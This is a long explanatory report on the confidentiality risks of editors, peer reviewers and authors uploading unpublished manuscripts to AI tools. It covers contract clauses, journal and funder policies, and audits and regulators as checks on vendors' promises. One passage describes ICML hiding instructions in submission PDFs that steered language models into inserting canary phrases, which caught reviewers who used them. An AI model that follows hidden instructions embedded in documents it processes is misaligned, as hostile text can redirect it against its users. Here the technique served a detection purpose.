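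The tribunal's remark is weaker than it sounds. ChatGPT isn't open-source, and an open-source tool run on the lawyer's own computer wouldn't send the document anywhere. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields notes that nobody argued the point before the tribunal or gave evidence on how the technology works, so the High Court need not follow the remark. He also notes that the tribunal approved of Microsoft Copilot, which sends documents to outside servers as well. A Copilot user's protection at work comes from the contract, and he thinks lawyers should ask of any tool whether its provider reserves the right to let a human see the text.

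Fields's question is a good one, though it may be stricter than he intends. Even Anthropic's newest models under a zero-retention agreement would fail it, because of the exception for flagged text. He is less convincing when he says the uploaded document survives only as lists of numbers. That may be true of what a model works with, but chatbot companies also keep the conversation in readable form.

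Other English lawyers disagree about how reassuring this is. Osborne Clarke thinks the High Court could decide that text typed into an open AI tool hasn't entered the public domain, or could choose a stricter rule like the one for patents. DLA Piper (2026) allows that there might be an exception where the loss of confidentiality is only theoretical, but calls it an unreliable fallback. Sir Colin Birss, the judge who heads the Chancery Division, said in a speech, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), that public AI systems "do not appear to be confidential". He added that there may be more to say about what exactly happens to the information. The speech isn't binding, but it suggests an English judge would be cautious in the ghostwriter's case.

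Proving a breach may not win the engineer much money if the chapter went no further. She could still refuse to work with the ghostwriter again and, depending on the agreement, end the contract. Regulated professionals have more to lose. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that, after a solicitor admitted doing this, the tribunal said any regulated lawyer who did the same would have to report themselves. That duty applies whether or not anyone at OpenAI opens the file.

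## What publishing contracts and peer-review rules require

Book editors, unlike English solicitors, have no regulator, so the author's contract and their employer's rules determine what they may do with a manuscript, including whether they may put it into ChatGPT. Journals and research funders set their own rules for reviewers, which tend to be stricter.

### Evidence that editors upload manuscripts

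The article in *The Bookseller* that alarmed Barcott in April 2026 relied on Gordon Wise, a literary agent at Curtis Brown in London. AI Humanist quotes Wise as calling it irresponsible for editors to put confidential manuscripts into ChatGPT to "read" them quickly. He added that, judging from conversations at the London Book Fair a month earlier, this "seems to have become a widely adopted practice". The novelist Mesha Maren's Zona Motel essay, *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI*, quotes him as alleging that the tools were producing summaries, comparisons and overviews of submissions that editors should have considered personally.

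This evidence is second-hand. In these quotations Wise names no editor, publisher or book, and he is repeating talk from a trade fair, where one story can spread quickly. *The Bookseller*'s headline attributed the claim to an agent and mentioned only "some editors", which Barcott changed to editors doing it "routinely". Jane Friedman, in *Editors and publishers using AI for manuscript summaries*, also reported that some editors were doing this, but she too relied on conversations at the fair, so she and Wise may have heard the same stories. Neither report establishes whether the editors used personal accounts or their employers' enterprise accounts, which is the most important detail for confidentiality.

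Dorn (2026), in *Publishers don’t know how to deal with AI*, asked more than 30 editors how they were dealing with AI-written submissions, and none would tell her anything. An anonymous employee of a corporate publisher later told her that operational staff were certainly using AI, and that layoffs had mostly hit managing editors and copy editors. The editors' silence isn't evidence that they upload manuscripts to AI tools, since Dorn asked them about AI-written submissions. The layoffs help explain why an editor with many unread submissions might be tempted to upload them.

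Rae (2026), in *Author Editor Relationships in the Age of AI*, reports that 22% of respondents to a 2025 *Bookseller* survey of people in the industry said they were "very much encouraged" to use generative AI, and 68% said their company had a policy on it. In North America, the book industry trade association BISG reports that 46% of individuals in a 2025 survey of 559 professionals used AI, and that the industry lacks consistent standards. These surveys don't show how many people had uploaded an unpublished manuscript.

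Some editors almost certainly upload manuscripts to AI tools, because the tools are cheap and the books are long, but nobody has shown that the practice is widespread.

### The Authors Guild's clause

The Authors Guild, a US professional association for writers, responded to the reports on 16 April 2026 with a statement and a clause that authors can ask publishers to put in their contracts. It revised the clause six days later. The table compares the original clause (Authors Guild, 2026) with the revised one.

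| Subject | 16 April | 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading the work or the author's personal information to "consumer-facing AI systems" | Only with the author's written permission | Only with written permission "or as otherwise agreed to hereunder" |
| If the author gives permission | Publisher must "use guardrails" to ensure that AI companies don't train on the manuscript | Publisher must ensure that "third-party" AI companies don't train on it, for example by opting out in settings |
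| Editing with AI | None, except basic spelling and grammar checks | No substantial editing, with the same exception |
| Changes the publisher proposes | Publisher guarantees that AI created none of them | No guarantee |

The revision strengthened the clause in one respect, by making the publisher responsible for the result. A publisher that promised only to "use guardrails" could argue that it had kept its word by taking precautions, even if they failed. Under the revised wording, the publisher must ensure the manuscript isn't used for training, so it breaks its promise if the AI company trains on the manuscript, whatever settings the editor chose. For example, an editor who has opted out in ChatGPT can still undo the protection by rating a summary. The Guild also assumes that all the common chatbots offer an opt-out, but the Stanford study found no clear way to opt out of Meta AI in 2025.

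The phrase "or as otherwise agreed to hereunder" weakens the clause because "hereunder" means elsewhere in the same contract, and large publishers already have general AI permissions in their contracts. Friedman relays a 2024 report that Penguin Random House had added a clause allowing it to use the work with AI tools "in the normal course of Publisher's operations". The only limit in the quoted wording is that the publisher won't use those tools to generate new published works in the style of the book. If a contract contained both clauses, the publisher could argue that the author had already agreed to uploads, including to ChatGPT.

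The publisher's duty to prevent AI training applies "when such permission is granted", meaning the author's written permission. If the editor relies on the general AI clause instead, it's unclear whether the duty applies, so the author may lose this protection.

Zona Motel quotes narrower wording from recent contracts at Knopf, a Penguin Random House imprint. It covers "Publisher-controlled" AI tools and gives indexing, search terms and book-club questions as examples. An editor's personal ChatGPT account is hardly publisher-controlled. A company's ChatGPT Enterprise account is harder to classify, because the publisher chooses the settings but OpenAI runs the model and the servers.

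The Authors Guild is inconsistent about how far the ban should reach. In its statement, it calls on publishers to get written permission before anyone uploads an author's work "into any AI". The clause covers only consumer-facing systems, which it doesn't define, and a Guild press release refers instead to platforms that train on the works. A fiction app built on OpenAI's API is a consumer product, but OpenAI doesn't train on its text by default. The clause could therefore apply to the app even if a ban on platforms that train did not.

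### The exception for internal tools

A separate clause in the Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* reserves to the author all rights to use the book for AI training or in AI outputs. But it lets the publisher use the work with "internal AI-powered tools" in the normal course of its internal operations without asking the author.

The clause lists marketing, advertising and searchability after the words "including but not limited to", so they are only examples, although the Guild's press release describes the exception as a narrow one for routine uses of these kinds. Summarising a manuscript for the sales team would probably qualify, and a publisher could argue that assessing whether to buy the author's next book does too. The clause doesn't require publishers to use an internal tool whose supplier never trains on the text. The Guild recommends isolated systems with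 safeguards against training, but only in its advice. The exception also doesn't clearly stop a publisher from fine-tuning its own internal model on its authors' books.

The Guild concedes in the same document that authors will likely have to allow internal use, and tells them to keep the exception tightly limited. Bernoff, in *Understanding and applying the Authors Guild recommended AI clauses in publishing contracts*, still considers the clause worth having. He calls it "the antidote to the publisher rights grab" because the author keeps every AI right that the contract doesn't expressly give away and can negotiate over each one. That is a good reason to ask for the clause, though the reason concerns licensing income more than secrecy.

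An author could tighten the exception with a sentence or two listing the permitted purposes instead of giving examples, forbidding anyone from training any model on the book, and requiring the publisher to name its AI suppliers.

### The clause tested on four people

Suppose a publisher has signed the 22 April version of the upload clause, with no general AI permission elsewhere in the contract.

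An editor uploads the novel to the company's ChatGPT Enterprise account and asks for a summary. This is an ordinary case, since Penguin Random House's owner, Bertelsmann, announced in January 2025 that it would use ChatGPT in many of its businesses, according to Publishers Weekly's *Bertelsmann Strikes Strategic Collaboration with OpenAI* (2025). The clause lists summaries among its purposes, but an enterprise account is not consumer-facing on any natural reading, so the editor needs no permission. OpenAI won't train on the novel by default, though it will keep a copy for as long as the employer has chosen. If the editor uses a personal ChatGPT Plus account instead, the publisher is in breach, even if the editor has opted out of training.

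A freelance copy-editor might paste chapters into a personal chatbot account to check for repeated phrases. The clause binds the publisher, but the freelancer isn't a party to the contract. The author could argue that the publisher is responsible for people it hires, and the publisher could reply that it never uploaded anything. The guarantee in the 16 April version would have helped, because it covered every AI-created change the publisher proposed, whoever made it. The clause could cover freelancers properly by requiring the publisher to impose the same ban on everyone it sends the manuscript to.

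Another editor opens the manuscript in Word at home, with Copilot switched on. It is doubtful whether opening a file counts as "uploading" it, particularly if the file is already in Microsoft's online storage. The Modern Humanities Research Association, a British scholarly society, warns in its policy for authors and reviewers that summary tools work by sending the text to the provider's servers, often without the user's prior consent. If the editor clicks "summarise" on a home plan, that looks like an upload to a consumer-facing system. The clause on editing permits basic spelling and grammar checks, but the upload clause contains no such exception. An editor who runs the novel through a consumer grammar service online may therefore comply with the editing clause but break the upload clause. A court would probably excuse this, because checking commas is unlike the purposes the upload clause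 lists.

Finally, an acquiring editor runs the manuscript through an AI-text detector. A detector is an AI system, and an estimate of who wrote a book is surely an assessment. Whether the detector is "consumer-facing" depends on whether the editor used a public website or a business account. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes how a UK publisher, reportedly Cornerstone, a division of Penguin Random House UK, ran a romance novel through the detector Pangram and raised suspicions about it. The author's agent then dropped her. She tried to clear her name with 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, and so disclosed far more unpublished material than she had submitted.

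The clause would not have helped her anyway, because her novel was still on submission and she had no contract with the publisher. Most of the manuscripts Wise was worried about were in the same position, since editors use summaries to decide whether to buy a book and sign a contract only after that. Until then, a manuscript has whatever protection the agent can get, such as a line in the cover letter saying the agent sends it on condition that nobody puts it into an AI tool. An editor who reads on after seeing that line would find it hard to claim ignorance, but whether the line creates an enforceable duty would depend on the circumstances.

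### What publishers accept

After the Guild published its clause, Friedman wrote that she had yet to hear of any agent or author who had got it into a contract. Contracts are private, so some may have succeeded without publicity. Clare Alexander of the literary agency Aitken Alexander told *The Bookseller* that agencies' rights teams were trying to agree robust wording, both to protect authors' work and to find out which publishers use AI tools. According to Rae, Alexander admitted that this had been difficult.

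Publishers have been readier to write rules for their own staff. The Bookseller's *Publishers outline AI practices in attempt to balance efficiency and creativity* reports that several of the largest UK groups have issued guidance. The most detailed public rules come from Hachette's American company, Hachette Book Group. Its *Author AI FAQ* (2025) bars employees and contractors from putting authors' work into large public models that train on what users submit. The company's lawyers, security staff and an AI working group review private tools before anyone uses them. As of March 2025, the company had not approved any generative AI tool for company-wide use.

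Hachette's rule covers contractors, which the Guild's clause doesn't mention. But Hachette's ban applies to models that train on submitted text, so an editor who has opted out of training could claim that it no longer applies. The Guild's clause would still cover that editor, because the account is still a consumer account.

Hachette separates "operational" uses of AI, which help it publish books, from "creative" uses that replace a human author, designer or translator. Hachette UK's *Our position on AI* makes the same distinction. The American company's list of possible operational uses includes finding comparable titles, analysing the themes of a text and identifying AI-written submissions. Wise complained about editors getting comparisons and overviews from ChatGPT, but Hachette could accept similar work if it had vetted the tool. A private tool therefore addresses the agents' worry about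 security but not their worry that nobody is reading the book.

Authors also owe their publishers confidentiality. Hachette's authors may put their own text into AI tools if the rights they have sold allow it. They are not supposed to enter other people's contributions, such as a translation, or Hachette's confidential sales figures and plans.

Other publishers are vaguer. Penguin (2024) lists three principles for Penguin Random House UK: champion human creativity, defend intellectual property and innovate responsibly. These do not settle whether an editor may upload a manuscript. In 2024, Macmillan encouraged staff to use a chatbot called NOA for emails, market research and brainstorming, but it later phased NOA out and has been trying to bring in Google's Gemini. AV Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors*, which summarises an investigation by *Wired*,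 quotes Macmillan's spokeswoman Kelly Collins as denying that management had directed anyone to use Gemini in the publishing process, including to evaluate agents' submission letters. Her statement does not address whether employees may do so on their own initiative.

### Why publishers want tools of their own

Penguin Random House introduced an internal tool called PRH ChatGPT in early 2024. The company told Hershberger (2024, *PRH Develops Generative AI Tool for Employees*) that it wanted employees to be able to experiment safely with generative AI in their daily work. According to Friedman's *Penguin Random House launches internal ChatGPT tool for employees*, the company offered the tool as an alternative to the public ChatGPT.

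The confidentiality argument for closed AI systems is fairly strong. Friedman points out that free tools for summarising long documents have existed for years, and that publishers can't easily monitor or control how employees use them. A sales team can't read every book it sells, and most editors wish they had more help. Friedman doubts that a contract clause will restrict AI use much, and thinks publishers who want to curb unsanctioned use are better off with closed systems designed for their needs. A ban would probably push some editors back to their personal accounts, where the default settings allow training and the employer can't see what they do.

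An enterprise account also leaves records. Rae asks how anyone would enforce the Guild's clause, since authors can't inspect an editor's chat history. But a publisher with compliance tools could search its own logs for a manuscript's title and tell the author what it found, if the logs still existed. The Guild's clause gives authors no right to request such a search, though adding one would be little burden for an honest publisher.

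Authors have reasons to dislike even a secure internal AI tool. One bestselling author told *Wired* that it was frustrating to watch publishers collect settlements from AI companies and then use AI to do their work. Another found invented quotations from her novel in its marketing copy. Data-retention settings will not resolve these complaints, which are about money and quality.

Writers' organisations mostly want AI terms written into the contract. When Penguin Random House added a ban on AI training to its copyright pages in 2024, Anna Ganley, chief executive of Britain's Society of Authors, welcomed the change. The Society said author contracts needed to change too, according to The Bookseller's *Penguin Random House underscores copyright protection in AI rebuff*. A copyright page is a notice to outsiders about what they may not do with a published book. It doesn't restrict the publisher,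 and an unpublished draft doesn't have one. The Australian Society of Authors encourages members and their agents to negotiate AI terms in every contract. It expects some publishers to resist, but argues that leaving the terms out will only lead to disputes later.

Agents' public advice has focused more on what authors do than on what editors do. In Poets & Writers' *The Writer in the Machine*, Hannah Bowman, speaking for the Association of American Literary Agents' AI committee, echoes another agent's warning that writers who copy AI text into their books may endanger their copyright.

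### Reviewers and editors of scholarly work

Scholarly publishing has dealt with this for longer, and its rules are more specific. A reviewer usually has no contract with the author. The author entrusts the paper to the journal, which sends it to a few specialists who agree to keep it confidential. Those specialists are often the author's direct competitors, so if the paper is exposed, the author may lose credit for being first as well as privacy.

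Some organisations forbid uploads altogether. The scientific publisher Elsevier instructs its book editors in *The use of generative AI and AI-assisted technologies in the editing process* not to put any part of an author's manuscript into a generative AI tool. It cites confidentiality, proprietary rights and, if the text contains personal details, data privacy. In 2023 it gave its journals' reviewers the same instruction and extended the ban to their reviews, so they could not ask a chatbot to polish the wording. The American Philosophical Society's APS Press bars its reviewers from entering content into any large language model.

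In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, banned its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, saying that nobody could guarantee where the tools would send the text, who would see it or how they might use it later. A grant application is at least as sensitive as a finished paper, because it describes experiments that no one has done yet.

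Other organisations allow uploads on conditions. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says in *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* that editors and reviewers should not upload manuscripts to AI systems "where confidentiality cannot be assured" unless the authors explicitly permit it. Cambridge University Press requires appropriate confidentiality safeguards and explicit permission from the owner of the intellectual property.

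The medical editors' rule requires either a secure tool or the authors' permission, while Cambridge requires both. In the table, "permission" means permission from the authors or rights owner, not from the journal.

| Rule | Secure tool, no permission | Ordinary tool, with permission | Secure tool, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cambridge University Press | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
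| Elsevier, book editors | Forbidden | No exception given | No exception given |
| APS Press | Forbidden | No exception given | No exception given |
| NIH, grant reviewers | Forbidden | No exception given | No exception given |

Under the medical editors' rule, a cardiologist who reviews a paper using her hospital's enterprise chatbot may need the journal's permission to use AI, but she doesn't need the authors' permission if she is satisfied that the tool is confidential. She has to judge that herself, and she may not be able to fully check the supplier's promises. For a Cambridge book, she would also have to ask the rights holder. Since many reviewers are anonymous to authors, the request would have to go through the editor.

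The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried both kinds of rule in 2026. Its conservative policy banned the use of language models in reviewing. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Reviewers could upload papers only to "privacy-compliant" tools, which included self-hosted models, institutional accounts, and consumer subscriptions with training turned off.

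The permissive policy is looser than it sounds because it includes consumer subscriptions. Even with training turned off, a ChatGPT Plus account stores the paper, and rating a reply overrides the opt-out. The conference considered such an account safe enough, but the Guild's clause prohibits using one without the author's permission.

### Why some rules ban every tool

Elsevier's and APS Press's bans on uploads to AI tools make no exception for a reviewer who runs an open-weight model offline on her own computer. Their stated reasons would hardly apply in that case, since the paper goes nowhere, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain a total ban. The most likely explanation is that a total ban is easy to understand and an exception would be hard to administer. A journal sends papers to thousands of volunteers and can't find out which accounts they use, which settings they have chosen, or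 whether they would recognise a zero-retention contract.

Funders and publishers also want the judgement of the expert they invited, so better data security alone would not resolve their objections to AI-written reviews. NIH forbids AI critiques partly to keep reviews original, and APS Press forbids reviewers from using generative AI to create a review.

Supporters of conditional rules can answer that many reviewers already use AI, and that a ban gives them no permitted way to do it safely. They can also point to the shortage of reviewers. Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* reports that Perlis, a journal editor, has found it harder to recruit them since the pandemic and thinks AI could widen the pool of people able to contribute to science. A conditional rule that names acceptable tools, such as a university's own chatbot, would be nearly as easy to follow as a ban, but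 the ICMJE rule doesn't name any.

West (2026), who studies scholarly publishers' AI policies at Appalachian State University, treats the choice between private and public tools as a major theme of those policies. The policies keep changing; in 2026, for example, the journals of the American Astronomical Society (AAS) announced new guidance, to take effect in the autumn, with separate documents for authors and reviewers. AAS explains that the two groups face different concerns, and gives the confidentiality of unpublished work as its example of a concern for reviewers.

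Authors have more freedom than reviewers to use AI tools almost everywhere, because they are risking their own work. Elsevier's *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content* makes authors responsible for checking that any tool they use keeps their unpublished manuscripts confidential. Letting authors decide whether reviewers may use these tools on their manuscripts, as Cambridge and the medical editors do, would be consistent with that freedom.

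### How often reviewers upload papers

Gavi reports that in a 2025 survey of about 1,600 scientists by the publisher Frontiers, about half said they had used AI to help with peer review. Not all of them will have uploaded a paper. Some will have asked a chatbot to explain a statistical test or soften a harsh paragraph they had written. But even a paragraph of a review can reveal a paper's findings, since reviews usually begin by summarising them.

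More than a quarter of the scientists on OpenAI's academic plan used it to assess manuscripts. That figure comes closer, because assessing a manuscript usually means giving it to the tool. But the figure includes people checking their own work.

ICML collected the most direct evidence. The organisers hid instructions in the PDF of each submission that told a language model to include particular phrases in its review. The phrases were random, like a canary string, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use them by chance. They appeared in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. In March 2026 the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers or their co-authors.

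One per cent is a minimum, because the trap caught only reviewers who had given the file to a model and kept the model's wording. It would have missed anyone who read the model's summary and wrote their own review, and anyone whose tool ignored the hidden text. Any such reviewers exposed the paper just as much as the ones the conference caught. The organisers also didn't learn which accounts the reviewers had used, so some of these papers may have gone to tools that never train on users' text.

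The rules also depend on reviewers noticing what their software does. A reviewer who opens a paper in a PDF program and accepts its AI assistant's offer to summarise it may not realise that she has put the paper into an AI tool, but MHRA's warning about summary tools applies to her.

### Editing companies

Many scientists, especially those who don't write in their first language, pay a company to correct a paper before they submit it. These companies see a great many papers before any journal does.

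Times Higher Education's *Editing companies are stealing unpublished research to train their AI* accuses academic editing companies of using clients' papers to build products. According to the article, one company bought a small AI firm, others hired AI engineers, and most have built language models since 2020. They now sell automatic editing tools, and one company advertised its tool as "trained on millions of research manuscripts" and improved by its own professionals. The article calls for editing companies to disclose this use and get clients' informed consent.

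The advertisement is suggestive, but it doesn't prove theft. Millions of research papers are freely available online, and a company could describe those as manuscripts too. Some clients may also have agreed, without noticing, to terms that allow training. Still, an editing company has a large stock of drafts paired with corrected versions, which are much more useful than published papers for training a model to polish rough prose. It would be surprising if companies building such a model hadn't used them.

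The article also overstates when it claims that such systems encode everything. A model trained once on a corrected paper probably learns more about correcting than about the paper, as the OpenAI experiment with rewritten emails suggests. The risk is greater if the company repeatedly trains a small model on papers from one narrow field, or keeps the originals for years in storage that someone could break into.

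Rules for reviewers don't cover editing companies, since the client is the author and chose to send the paper. A chemist could send a paper to an editing company that trains AI on it, then submit it to a journal that bans all AI in peer review. Before sending a draft, she would need to find out whether the company trains on clients' text, whether its human editors use outside AI tools, and how long it keeps the file. A company that promises only to keep manuscripts confidential could still train on them if it regards training its own model as an internal use.

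## Whether enterprise guarantees can be checked

A company that sells AI tools to publishers or universities usually promises not to store the text it receives beyond an agreed period, let people read it, train models on it, or pass it to anyone outside an agreed list of suppliers. All four promises have exceptions, and a company could break any of them without the customer noticing. For example, an editor who asks ChatGPT Enterprise for a summary would get the same summary even if OpenAI broke these promises.

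A customer can look for evidence beyond the company's word. Auditors examine a sample of the company's procedures, regulators can demand its internal records, and remote attestation lets outsiders check cryptographically which software a server is running. A contract also lets the customer sue if the company breaks its promises. A writer who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need these guarantees.

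| Promise | Contract | Audit report | Regulator or data request | Remote attestation | Own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Damages, up to a cap | Tests of deletion procedures | Europeans can ask for a copy of their personal data | Strong, if the published code saves nothing | The writer controls every copy |
| Not read | Duty of confidentiality on staff | Tests of who has access | Regulators can demand access records | Strong, if the code gives staff no way in | No provider staff involved |
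| Not trained on | A ban, sometimes only by default | Only if the auditor tested a control on this | Regulators can have models deleted | Strong, if the code sends nothing to training | The model file stays the same |
| Not passed on | List of subprocessors, with a right to object | Partial, through checks on suppliers | Europeans can ask who received their data | Covers the server, not the app around it | Depends on backups and syncing |

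### What the contracts promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may not train models on a business customer's prompts or on Claude's replies. It must treat both as the customer's confidential information and share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them and have accepted similar confidentiality duties. It must destroy them promptly on request, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep.

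OpenAI used broader wording in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, promising not to use customers' content "to develop or improve the Services" unless they explicitly agreed. Read literally, that also stops OpenAI from testing a new model on a publisher's manuscripts, even though testing isn't strictly training. OpenAI kept the right to use the content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

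A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). A publisher's lawyer needs to read both the main agreement and OpenAI's *Service Terms*, a separate document with rules for individual products, because the *Service Terms* prevail wherever the two conflict. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively.

In its data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) publishes the names of the subprocessors it passes text to, and a customer has 30 days to object to a new one. If the two sides can't agree on an alternative, either may end the affected service, and the customer gets a refund of prepaid fees. OpenAI must impose comparable duties on the subprocessors and is liable for what they do. These terms would have helped Notion's customers learn in advance that a company such as Fireworks would hold their chats, provided they read the notices.

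The addendum also gives customers a limited right to audit OpenAI. A customer may use it once a year at its own expense, and only to the extent that data protection law requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of existing audit reports instead. The addendum defines "Customer Data" as personal data, so a publisher could use the audit right to ask about authors' names and addresses but would struggle to use it to trace what happened to a plot.

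Even a successful audit might not reassure the author. The results are OpenAI's confidential information, so a publisher that audited the company and found no problems couldn't freely share the findings with its authors.

### What a broken promise is worth

Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had the same kind of cap, and the current one keeps it, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

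A year's fees might be a serious sum for a large publisher, but not for a novelist. The thriller writer who asked twenty questions about a whole book sent the model about 2.4 million tokens, which would cost $12 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. If the writer had bought the service directly and used it for nothing else that year, the most they could recover under the cap would be $12 plus the price of the replies, even if the leak had cost them a $50,000 book deal.

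Anthropic's terms also exclude lost profits and lost business, the main losses the novelist would claim. OpenAI's 2025 agreement did not exclude lost profits from claims for breach of confidentiality, although the liability cap still applied. OpenAI lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, so a customer who proved that it had deliberately and secretly trained on manuscripts might have recovered far more. Anthropic lists no such exception, but California law, which governs its agreement with customers outside Europe, restricts how far a company can limit its liability for deliberate harm.

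Both agreements allow a court order against further disclosure. If a customer learned of a breach early enough, stopping the text from spreading would be worth more than the damages.

An author whose publisher uploaded the manuscript is worse off, because the contract is between the publisher and the AI company. Under Anthropic's terms, the publisher guarantees that it has the rights and permissions to submit the text. If the author sued Anthropic over the upload, the publisher would generally have to pay for Anthropic's defence, unless the claim arose from Anthropic's breach or misconduct. Publishers therefore have a financial reason to ask authors before uploading their manuscripts.

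### Whether one author can buy these terms

Individuals can get most of the business terms. Anthropic applies its commercial terms to "you or the organization" that opens an account with an API key. It says the services are not for consumer use, but a professional novelist preparing a book for sale can reasonably claim to be using them for business. The novelist can enter the key in a fiction app that accepts one, or in a chat program on their own computer, and pay for each request.

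A two-person literary agency on ChatGPT Business gets the usual promise about training, but OpenAI (2026) promises control over data retention only to ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers.

A single author can't easily get zero data retention, which companies grant by agreement, or a change to the liability clause, because both take bargaining power. Authors could gain that power by acting together. A writers' association could negotiate one enterprise contract and sell access to its members.

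### What auditors examine

AI companies advertise three main outside checks. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests a company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer files, against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a newer one for managing the development and use of AI. Certification bodies audit companies against both ISO standards and normally return each year during the three-year life of a certificate.

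| Check | What the outsider examines | OpenAI products covered | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether controls worked between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026 | API and ChatGPT business products | Only through controls that the report lists |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company manages security systematically | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Not specifically |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the company manages AI systematically | Consumer and business products, and the models | Yes, as a management process |

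OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists the products that each audit or certificate covers. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* gives the SOC 2 dates, but only logged-in users can open the report. OpenAI's SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate don't cover personal plans, so a ChatGPT Plus subscriber has to rely mainly on ISO 42001. Anthropic also has SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates for its commercial products.

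A SOC 2 report can provide useful evidence about whether a company trains on customers' text. If OpenAI has told its auditor that it keeps business customers' text out of training data, the report should describe a control for this, perhaps a filter that blocks those accounts whenever staff export conversations. The auditor would then check whether the filter was on and who could change it. A publisher's security team can check for this control, because a report that covers only passwords, backups and staff vetting can be entirely favourable without showing whether customers' text is used for training.

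Auditors don't search the finished training data for customers' manuscripts. An ISO 42001 assessor checks whether the company has procedures for choosing data, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes, but the certificate doesn't establish that a particular training run left out a particular text. OpenAI says it filters and disconnects ChatGPT conversations before training, but cites no outside check.

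Auditors also work from samples. Suppose that 1% of the occasions on which staff opened customer files broke the rules, and that the auditor examined 25 occasions chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one violation would be

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

so the auditor would probably miss the problem. The tests are better at finding failures that affect everything, such as a deletion program that hasn't run for months. Timing limits them too. A fault that began in October 2026 would fall in the next reporting period, and customers probably wouldn't read about it until the second half of 2027.

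All of this assumes an honest audit. The start-up Delve helps other companies obtain SOC 2 and ISO certificates. In March 2026 the anonymous whistleblower deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused it of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without real checks. Delve disputes this and attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients, including Wispr Flow, whose AI dictation app some writers use, said they were moving to competitors.

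The allegations are unproved and don't involve OpenAI or Anthropic. They matter most for small companies, including the makers of writing apps, which often buy this kind of automated help because a conventional audit is slow and expensive. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may bear the liability. Before trusting an app's certificate, a publisher can ask for the full report, which is much stronger evidence than a badge on a web page, and check who signed it.

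### What regulators can do

The US Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive their customers. In a January 2024 post, its staff wrote that AI companies may break the law if they promise not to train models on customers' data and then secretly do so. They said this covers promises in advertising as well as contracts, and promises to small businesses as well as consumers. They also warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms to allow a new use.

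The best-known precedent is the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, which was true only for users in some places. It had also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The order required the company to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had built with users' pictures. Deleting the models matters for a novelist because deleting a manuscript from a server doesn't remove it from a model trained on it.

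Recent enforcement has been milder. On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had violated its own privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million users' photos, with location and other information. OkCupid's founders had invested in the company, but it had no business relationship with OkCupid, which put no contractual limits on how it could use the photos.

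The recipient was Clarifai, which trained facial-recognition models on the data in 2014, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data, and then told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models too. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and that the settlement included no financial penalty. Unlike many earlier orders, the settlement did not require a continuing compliance programme, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). It permanently bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data.

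About twelve years passed between the transfer and the deletion, and the FTC alleges that the companies spent much of that time concealing the transfer. The agency got information from OkCupid that no user could have obtained, but it had to go to court to do so. A book has usually been published or abandoned long before a regulator finishes a case like this. Writers can't sue under the FTC's statute themselves, and the agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

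### Asking for the data in Europe

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, a right Americans mostly lack. The company must usually respond within a month and free of charge. People can also ask why the company holds the data, how long it will keep it and who has received it. Regulators can enter company premises, inspect computers and fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

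The right covers personal data, which may or may not include a novel. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data because they reflected the candidate's knowledge and way of thinking. A manuscript stored under its author's name could qualify for the same reason, though a plot about invented people is less directly related to its author than exam answers are to the candidate.

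De-identified copies are harder to reach because a company that can't tell whose text it holds doesn't normally have to answer a request about it, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. An author could try sending a few distinctive sentences and asking the company to search for them. OpenAI promises not to re-identify such data except where the law requires it, so the promise wouldn't necessarily block the request. The company could still object that searching years of training data is disproportionate, and a regulator or court might have to decide.

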